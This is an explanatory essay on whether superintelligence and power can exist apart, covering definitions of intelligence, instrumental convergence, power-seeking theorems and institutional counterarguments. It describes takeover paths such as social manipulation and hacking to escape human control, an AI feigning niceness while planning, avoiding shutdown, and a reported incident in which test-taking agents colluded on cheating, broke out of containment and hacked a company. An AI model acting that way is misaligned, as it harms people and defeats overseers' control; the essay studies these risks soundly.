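# Superintelligence and power: whether either can exist without the other

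## The two questions and the meanings of intelligence and power

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than the best human minds. Most people who write about the idea today are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI), and many write about it because they expect such a mind to be powerful enough to remake an economy or end a civilisation. But intelligence and power are different properties, and separating them raises two questions. Could a superintelligence exist without the power to change the world on a large scale? And could something have that power without being superintelligent?

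The first question is whether superintelligence can exist without power. A possible example is an AI system that reasons better than every living scientist, but whose designers made it solve only the problem it is given and otherwise leave the world alone. The second is whether power can exist without superintelligence, as in an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid is the easier case because such objects exist and nobody supposes that they think. The self-limiting AI is hypothetical, and people disagree about whether anyone could build it. They disagree partly because they define "intelligence" differently, and writers can largely settle the first question by their choice of definition before they consider any evidence.

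### What counts as a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos (2021) adopts this wording and uses "savant" for any computing system that far outperforms people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold.

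Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is broad. His earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* lists "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" among the fields he has in mind. A machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician but has poor social skills would therefore fall short. A superintelligence must also be better than humans at persuasion and negotiation, which are skills people use to acquire power, although the definition does not require it to have any power.

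The definition also measures the mind against human performance, and the earlier paper compares it with "the best human brains". Neither wording implies that the mind could outdo a research institute, a government or all of humanity working together.

Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" in a quite different sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order applies the term to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

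### Two senses of intelligence

In one sense, intelligence is a set of mental abilities. Fifty-two experts signed a statement describing it as a "very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. An examiner could measure these abilities in a closed room with pencil and paper, and IQ tests are designed to do this.

The other sense defines intelligence by results. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions by psychologists and found two common features: an individual dealing with surroundings it does not fully know, and a goal at which it can succeed or fail. From these they drew their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

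They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent is any rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. An environment is any rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 for how well things are going. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. A good agent guesses one, and changes its guess if the tosses reveal a bias. Legg and Hutter calculate the total reward the agent can expect in each environment, where the total can never exceed 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of these expected totals over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats this as one of the main candidates for a definition that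 fits any kind of mind.

Legg and Hutter see no conflict with the 52 experts. They regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they prefer not to specify which capacities an agent needs. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for the first question. If being intelligent means being able to get what you want in almost any situation, then a superintelligence can do that by definition, and that ability is a good part of what people mean by power. The definition therefore settles about half of the question before anyone has looked at the evidence.

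The choice of definition matters a great deal when judging an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Davis criticised the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. This is a fair challenge if intelligence means mental ability, and evidence from history or experiments could support or weaken it, but it comes close to contradicting itself if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals.

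The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same difficulty when he defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve goals. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls that the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel admits that he had "basically defined intelligence as power", and adds that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

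That concession goes too far, at least for Legg and Hutter's version. Stalin got his way in one environment, from one position in it. Sotos uses him to make the opposite point, that Stalin's brain could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 because it was attached to the Soviet security apparatus, and could not have done so in Switzerland. Legg and Hutter's measure ranges over every computable environment, so having been in Moscow adds very little to Stalin's score. The measure also isn't a record of success. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and hands each over if the player says yes. The player doesn't know that saying yes in the thirteenth round will get them shot. Yes is still the intelligent answer given what the player knows, and an unintelligent player who says no survives by luck.

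The power in this definition is conditional. The agent would do well in most situations, but its actual situation may not be one of them, so the definition is enough to answer only half of the question.

A goal can also be small. An agent that wants to finish a calculation and disturb nothing else succeeds completely when it does so. Legg and Hutter even describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is as good a policy as any other. They also exclude the case that the first question is about. They allow that an agent might be intelligent and have no desire to use its intelligence on its surroundings, but reply that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would be "of no practical consequence". This exclusion is sensible for people designing a measure, but it isn't evidence that such minds are impossible.

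*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which Legg and Hutter compiled, includes a definition that suits this report better: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The other parts would include hands, money, allies and legal authority, and a mind might have much of the computational part but very little of the rest. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* illustrates this with chess. A player far better than any human can lose to an ordinary person with a full set of pieces if it has only a king and pawns.

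Intelligence should therefore be defined as mental ability, because that leaves the first question open. But mental ability should include more than puzzle-solving. Patel's alternative to the goal-achieving definition is skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes, and Patel remarks that "the physicists are not running the world". That is true, but physicists are not superintelligences in Bostrom's sense, since most of them are no better than other people at winning votes or raising armies.

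### Three senses of power

Power has at least as many meanings as intelligence. The broadest is impact, the size of the change a thing causes, whether or not anything chose that change. In this report, a superpower is anything that can cause changes on the scale of a civilisation, such as the asteroid. This meaning is unrelated to the usual one of a powerful state.

Steering power is the ability to choose which of many large outcomes comes about. The asteroid has none, because its orbit fixes where it goes, while a head of government has some. Steering power comes in degrees, and it can be narrow even when the possible impact is vast. Sotos imagines a world with 3,000 molecular biologists who each know how to bring down civilisation. Any one of them could decide whether it falls, but that knowledge wouldn't let them make it richer or better governed.

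Advantage over rivals is the ability to prevail against others who want something else. It can be large even when the stakes are tiny. A chess champion, for example, has an enormous advantage over other players, but it affects nothing outside the game. It can also be absent when the stakes are extremely high, as with Sotos's biologists, who have no advantage over one another. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a singleton, which *Superintelligence 8* explains as something internally coordinated that has no opponents.

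People arguing about AI easily shift from one of these senses to another. Someone may show that AI will transform the economy, which is a claim about impact, and then speak as if AI will decide what the economy is for. Or someone may show that one system could beat every human negotiator, and forget that the other side might have ten equally good systems. *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that Shane Legg, who helped write the goal-achieving definition and later co-founded DeepMind, expected superintelligent AI to be "something approaching absolute power". Read literally, this claim covers all three senses, so evidence of great impact would not be enough to establish it.

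Suppose the self-limiting system from the beginning works out a cure for a common cancer, prints the recipe and stops. Sotos counts words among the means by which a mind acts, and gives the example of Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped to set off the American Revolution. By that standard, a system that only answers questions can have a very large impact through the people who act on its answers. Its steering power may still be slight, provided that people choose the questions and can judge the answers before they use them. But if they follow whatever it prints, its choice of answer determines what happens, so it does have steering power.

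### The four combinations

The table has four cells, one for each combination of intelligence and power. "Powerful" here means able to cause changes on the scale of a civilisation, which is power in the sense of impact.

| | Powerful | Not powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent | A superintelligence with access to laboratories and willing helpers: it could design a plague and get people to make it. | A superintelligence with no way to send out words or signals: nothing that it works out reaches anyone. |
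| Not superintelligent | A large asteroid: it needs only mass and speed to do its damage. | A pocket calculator: it beats people at arithmetic and changes nothing large by itself. |

The plague scenario is Bostrom's, and Sotos retells it to argue that malicious people with good software are the nearer danger. The other three examples are Sotos's own. Because the table sorts by impact, it groups things that differ in steering power. For example, Stalin at the head of the Soviet state chose his victims, but he belongs in the same cell as the asteroid.

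The self-limiting system is harder to classify than the isolated one. It may have every skill and connection that a dangerous system would need, and differ only in how its designers made it behave. Whether it is powerful depends on whether an ability counts as power when the design prevents its use. The sensible way to judge its danger is to ask what it would do in the situations it is likely to meet, including those in which its limits fail or somebody removes them.

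### Possible, likely and lasting

If the two questions asked only what is possible, the answer to both would be yes, because one consistent example is enough to show that something could exist. The asteroid is such an example for the second question. For the first, Sotos points out that a mind that can neither communicate with the outside world nor move anything in it cannot affect human lives, however intelligent it is. Doctors call a patient in that condition "locked-in". A locked-in superintelligence is a coherent example of superintelligence without power.

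Whether a superintelligence without power is likely to exist depends on what people will build and what their methods will produce. Few people would pay for a completely sealed mind, because it would be no use to them. Self-limiting systems are more serious candidates. A common argument against them is that anything that wants an outcome has a reason to want whatever would help bring it about, and power helps with nearly everything. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an AI Impacts essay on the argument that AI threatens human survival ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), replies that this applies to a system that ranks every possible outcome on one consistent scale and always goes for the best. Other systems, which the essay calls "pseudo-agents", may tend towards an outcome in many circumstances and still pass up good opportunities to pursue it. The essay maintains that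 pseudo-agents can exist, but this doesn't show how often training a very capable AI would produce one.

Superintelligence without power might not last. Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and at once has a perfect plan for resisting human attack. But the plan requires seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, or radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, and these take time to make no matter how brilliant the planner is. Until they are made, the machine is superintelligent but not yet powerful. Sotos calls this period a "vulnerability window", in which people could still frustrate the plan. The example supports the hope he draws from it, but the weakness it describes is temporary. A superintelligence might start in the powerless cell of the table and leave it, either through its own efforts or because an owner wanted more from it and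 connected it to more things.

Most of the dispute is about how likely a superintelligence is to lack power, and for how long. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring power can agree that a locked-in mind would be harmless while it stayed locked in, and still think that few of the systems people build would start out locked in and fewer would stay that way.

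## The case that a superintelligence would become powerful

Anyone who expects a superintelligence to become powerful has to show that it could get power, which a locked-in mind could not, and that it would try to, which a self-limiting system would not. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the philosopher's 2014 book, includes a separate premise about ability, which is that an early superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on earth" under its control, people included. The claim about physical means is harder to defend, because a program running on somebody else's computer starts with none.

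### How a mind could get the means to act

Bostrom's book lists six skills, which he calls cognitive superpowers, that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. This is a narrower sense of "power" than the one that applies to asteroids. *Superintelligence 8* summarises what an AI could do with each skill.

| Cognitive superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
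| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and getting people to do what it wants |
| Hacking | Escaping human control and stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on everything else |

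A skill counts as a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. This is much stricter than the definition of superintelligence, so a new superintelligence might have none of the six. Bostrom argues that it wouldn't need them all at first, because it could use one skill to acquire others. An AI that was excellent at AI research but bad with people could design better social skills for itself. A persuasive AI that was poor at research could talk human researchers into helping it, and one that was good at business could hire them.

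An AI could get equipment in much the same way, without having a body, if people were willing to act on what it wrote. A system that can only exchange messages with people can still sell useful work, such as software, designs or advice, and use the money to buy more computers, which do more work. It can also use money and persuasion to recruit helpers, who can rent a workshop and do physical work without needing to know whom they are working for. If the system designs something valuable, companies will build it for their own reasons.

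A superintelligence might not need to seize much of its power, because its users might hand over a great deal before it tried to take any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales observes that people already let AI systems drive cars, trade stocks and operate military drones.

Money and helpers are useful only while other people cooperate, which is a weakness in this argument. When the reading group behind *Superintelligence 8* discussed a trading AI that had gathered trillions of dollars, one participant replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance. This reply is convincing for an AI that wins conspicuously in one market. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI tries to avoid the problem through secrecy. It improves itself, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only afterwards.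 But the more equipment a plan requires, the harder it is to hide and the longer it takes to carry out, as with the smallpox doses in Sotos's example.

Bostrom also concludes that human intelligence would be enough for an agent to take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its survival and free of opponents. This may well be right, but it makes superintelligence look less important, since the agent's success would depend mostly on having no opponents.

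Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, don't expect human opposition to help much. One chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "We'd Lose", and its online supplement calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence "a dicey affair".

### The comparison with other animals

The human species is the main evidence that more intelligence would bring much more ability. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their book with a chapter called *Humanity's Special Power*. Bostrom argues that humans dominate the planet because they have a slightly expanded set of mental faculties, which suggests that a much larger expansion would bring extreme power.

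The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a more careful version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He argues that no other species could have made Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider or the Bingham Canyon Mine, and he attributes them largely to human abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He defines intelligence as these abilities rather than as success in achieving objectives, so his claim isn't true by definition. He also argues that human brains are nowhere near the limit of what is possible. A brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast.

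Ernest Davis objects to Bostrom's reasoning that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with people as a person compares with a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith concedes a similar point, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that accumulated culture explains a good part of human dominance. People can also choose a good deal about how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

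The comparison is good evidence that a difference between minds can lead to an enormous difference in power, but it doesn't show how much power a given difference brings. The step from mouse to chimpanzee brought very little control over other species, while the step from chimpanzee to human brought a great deal, so someone extrapolating from them could reasonably expect almost anything from the next step.

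### Why it would seek power

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A faulty AI in charge of an electricity grid might cut off a town during a storm. That could do serious harm, but only as much as the system's existing power allowed, and the system wouldn't resist engineers who came to fix it. A system that sought more power would work against them. Carlsmith therefore regards power-seeking as the most likely way for an AI's unintended behaviour to end in permanent catastrophe.

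Bostrom combines two theses to explain why an AI would seek power even if nobody had asked it to. The orthogonality thesis is that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow illustrates both with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, which might want to calculate the digits of pi or to put the Nike logo on the moon. Whichever it wants, Sia seems more likely to succeed if it has the five means on Bostrom's list: survival, unchanged goals, a better mind, better technology and more resources.

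In a well-known example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician and an AI proved it in November 2026 without converting the planet, but that doesn't refute Minsky, because the proof was his machine's only goal.

Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is narrower than Bostrom's and doesn't require superintelligence. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans using a model of the world, and understand what power over people would do for them. If such a system makes plans in pursuit of a flawed objective, he expects that in at least some circumstances it would also seek power that its designers never intended it to have. This is part of a longer argument about what will happen by 2070:

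1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would never seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some systems in use do seek such power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
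6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and arrived at about 5% for the whole argument. A year later he raised this to more than 10%. Both figures are alarming for a catastrophe of this size, but they also mean that even Carlsmith, a careful defender of the argument, thought at least one step would probably fail.

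### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of instrumental convergence. Its agent takes actions to move between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the agent values being there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the highest possible total discounted reward.

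They define the power of a state as the value that an agent could achieve from it, averaged over many possible goals. Pick a reward function at random, work out the best total the agent could get starting from that state, and then average the results over all the reward functions that might have come up. In symbols:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is the reward function, R(s) is the reward for the starting state s, and V(s, γ) is the best discounted total available from s under R. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over its starting state. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

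Suppose, for example, that an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door opens into room A, and the right door opens into a hallway leading to rooms B, C and D. Once the agent enters a room, it can never leave. Nobody knows what the agent values, so each place gets a random reward between 0 and 1.

In room A, the agent has to accept whatever A is worth, which is ½ on average. In the hallway, it can choose the best of three rooms, and the highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is ¾ on average. The power of room A is therefore ½ and the power of the hallway is ¾. With only two rooms off the hallway, its power would be ⅔.

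An agent patient enough that a moment in the hallway hardly matters should choose the door that leads to the most valuable room. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the most valuable, and three of them are on the right, so the right door is best three times in four. An agent that cared only about its next step would be equally likely to choose either door, because room A and the hallway are equally likely to have the higher reward.

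The result doesn't depend on drawing the numbers evenly. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 orders, and the largest lands in room A in only six of them. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of reshuffling in their general proofs. They show, roughly, that if one set of options contains a copy of another set, at least as many reshufflings favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

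The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which resembles a room with no exit. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it best to avoid being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

From there, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, would disempower others.

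### What the theorem leaves open

The philosopher David Thorstad, who had already criticised these results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), thinks that people fail to distinguish three claims: that power would be useful for almost any goal, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but that most of the arguments support only the first. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

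Thorstad objects to the theorem by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge number of connected states that an agent can never leave once it enters, and where it can only do something harmless such as counting sheep. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If agents really would go in, we could easily avoid the danger by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The example of the two doors has the same weakness. If somebody divides room A into ten corners, allows the agent to settle in any of them, and gives each corner its own random reward, the left door becomes the best choice ten times in thirteen, although the building hasn't changed.

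An even more serious problem is that trained systems don't have randomly drawn goals. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values. If he adds blackmail and murder to his options, most reshufflings of his values will favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. AI developers likewise choose their training data and rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

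Given this objection, the theorem can't serve as a forecast, but trained goals aren't necessarily safer than random ones. A company that trains agents to finish long, difficult tasks rewards them for persisting and for acquiring whatever they need. Goals shaped this way could make power-seeking more likely than random goals would.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, and still finds little support for Bostrom. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. That includes a choice between calculating more digits of pi and stopping to seize humanity's resources, because Sia might prefer not to interrupt its calculations. And if Sia's only desire were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would delay the delivery.

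The equal odds are consistent with the example of the two doors, because the right door's advantage comes entirely from the agent's ability to choose again later. If somebody else picked the agent's room at random after it went through the right door, the two doors would be equally likely to be the better choice. Gallow also finds this bias, which he describes as a bias towards acts that leave more choices open, and finds two others, towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. There is no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources, though any of these might keep choices open in a particular case. The biases can also be small. In one illustration with three possible acts, the most likely has a 38% chance and the least likely 29%.

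Other philosophers question even the parts Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without trying to preserve its goals. Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

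### Replies to the critics

One reply extends the mathematics to systems that don't behave optimally, since no real system does. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves similar results for a wide range of decision-makers that somebody could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. These include any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power "for most parameter settings of the reward function", to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. The extension answers the complaint about optimality but not the one about random goals, since developers don't choose parameter settings blindly.

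Carlsmith's argument is less vulnerable to the criticism because it doesn't assume random goals or perfect maximisers. It requires only that power will sometimes be useful to a planning system with a flawed objective, and that nothing else in the system's objectives will stop it from seeking power. Carlsmith accepts that objectives can distinguish acceptable ways of gaining power from unacceptable ones, so he and Thorstad disagree mainly about whether training will give AI systems something like Thorstad's own unwillingness to rob banks.

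Thorstad is fairly optimistic about the goals that training would give an AI. He knows of many cases in which training produced the wrong goal. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys, for example, collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in a place with plenty of keys. But many of these cases involve very simple systems, and language models understand a great deal about what people want. To illustrate this, he borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's scenario of an AI that is told to cure cancer and gives everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. Thorstad told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with that single aim, and asked whether it would do the same. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

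The answer is evidence that GPT-4o understood the moral problem, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model would do midway through a long task that was going badly, when nobody was asking about ethics.

### What AI agents have done in tests

Carlsmith's example of resource-seeking is a game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take control of the blocks and build barricades with them. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the barricades, the hiders learned to grab the ramp first and lock it away. The experiment shows that trained players can learn to control resources as a means to another goal. But these players had little else to do in their small world, and the trainers weren't trying to discourage this behaviour.

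Much more striking evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the hack at OpenAI's offices over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

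The agents had been taking a test that mistakenly included some tasks with no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 of them used the board to coordinate ways of cheating, and hundreds broke out of the environments meant to contain them. In an interview that September, Ajeya Cotra said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat. She summarised their attitude as "we should increase our capabilities, our knowledge, our freedom of action".

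This is close to a textbook case of instrumental convergence. The agents had no instructions to acquire infrastructure, and they damaged a real company's security to do better on a test. The case also weakens Thorstad's inference from GPT-4o's reply, because the agents broke into another company's systems even though they could presumably have explained why doing so is wrong.

Still, the agents were only trying to pass a test. In Thorstad's terms, the incident supports the claim that AI agents will pursue power, but it doesn't show them pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. Some agents even sacrificed their own environments to pass information to others, which is odd if each had a strong drive to preserve itself but makes sense if they were working for the group. Cheating was also the only way to succeed at the impossible tasks, so we can't infer from the incident how often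 agents would behave like this in ordinary work.

### Whether an AI's gain would be humanity's loss

Bales asks whether people would have to lose power if a superintelligence gained a great deal of it. He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. The instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, which is also what Turner and colleagues measure. But one agent can gain this kind of power without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and able to do more, and the patients can do more too. It would therefore take further argument to show that humanity would lose power if an AI gained it.

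Bales names three ways people could lose power. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its steering power, which is its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. These can happen separately. For example, people might live comfortably but no longer have any say in the world's direction.

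An AI might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that both reasons apply only within a certain range of ability. A weak system couldn't dominate anyone, and an extremely strong one would have little use for human workers and little to fear from human resistance. Even within that range, trade might serve the system better than force. People would fight back if it attacked them, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, but they might willingly work for it if it paid them.

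A system at the upper end of this range, with no need to dominate people, could still be dangerous to them. It might want the land, energy and materials that they depend on, and if people were of no use to it, it would have one less reason to avoid harming them. As Yudkowsky, whom Gallow quotes, put it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

How much power an AI would take depends heavily on the scope of its goals. A system whose only goal is to give good advice about one share purchase in the next minute has no use for control of civilisation. If its goal were instead to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, it could always use more resources and might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case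 for expecting this speculative. He also considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals this broad.

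## The case that power comes mainly from institutions and accumulated technology

Some writers think people are powerful because they hold positions that others respect and because they inherit tools and knowledge that took centuries to accumulate. On this view, a superintelligence with neither would start with little power. These writers disagree with the earlier arguments that a capable enough system could earn, persuade or hack its way to everything else it needs.

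### Authority and trust

Patel made the argument about authority in a May 2026 essay, which also uses Stalin to show the problem with defining intelligence as success. The most powerful people aren't the best at abstract reasoning, and Patel suspects that extreme power correlates more closely with height than with skill at abstract reasoning.

According to Patel, powerful people have "the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate". Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about where power comes from, because their designers set them up to reward strategic reasoning. In real politics, no rule gives the players comparable starting positions.

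Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that developers are making AI more intelligent by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that getting better at coding has little to do with gaining power. That may be true of current AI systems, but it does not protect against a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which would by definition have excellent social skills.

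Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Britain had many inventors like him, and their intelligence helped it build a global empire without doing much for the inventors themselves. Similarly, an AI system could make the firm that runs it powerful without gaining much power itself.

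### Counting tools as part of human ability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute power mainly to technology. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will transform society over decades as institutions adapt. They also apply the word to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call superintelligence a slippery concept and propose "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power". Capability is roughly how well a system performs tasks, and power is the ability to change one's surroundings. They think power is what matters when judging AI's effects.

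They also deny that human power comes from human brains. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI. Since people can use a better AI too, it also makes them harder to outperform. So they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

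The blogger Scott Alexander objected that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander assumes ability is biological, a view they reject. They expect teams of modern forecasters with polling data, training and computers to get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow.

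Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to an AI that improves its own design. Many of the limits on its power would come from laws, organisations and its users' habits, so it couldn't remove them by redesigning itself. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that speculative writers treat advanced AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

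*AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, argues that comparing AI with people who use AI makes human superiority true almost by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. Chess shows how little such superiority can mean. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers, but the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

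Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because fast calculation helps so much in it. Forecasting will be a fairer test, and the early results don't support their view. According to the same critique, language models had overtaken the median public forecaster by May 2026. The models were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute projected that they would catch up by mid-2027.

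Counting people and their tools together also hides who is choosing. If an AI writes a general's plans and the general signs them without understanding them, the pair may be very powerful, but most of the steering power belongs to the AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, who ran Apple for many years. When machines replaced muscles, people moved on to working with their brains, and it isn't obvious what they would move on to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. But this assumes that people can keep control, which is the point in dispute.

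### Brains without civilisation

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman challenges the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, arguing that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. He says technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that it is very unlikely people became innately more intelligent just before the Industrial Revolution. Chapman exaggerates a little, since people had fire and had spread across most of the world long before they farmed, but humans did go from stone axes to nuclear weapons with the same kind of brain.

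Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts compares an imagined Stone Age genius, Alice, with an average American today, Bob. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Almost all the intelligence behind Bob's power came from Alice and everyone who lived in between, who shared their discoveries and passed them on. Bob also benefits from far better coordination, through banks, instant messages and global trade.

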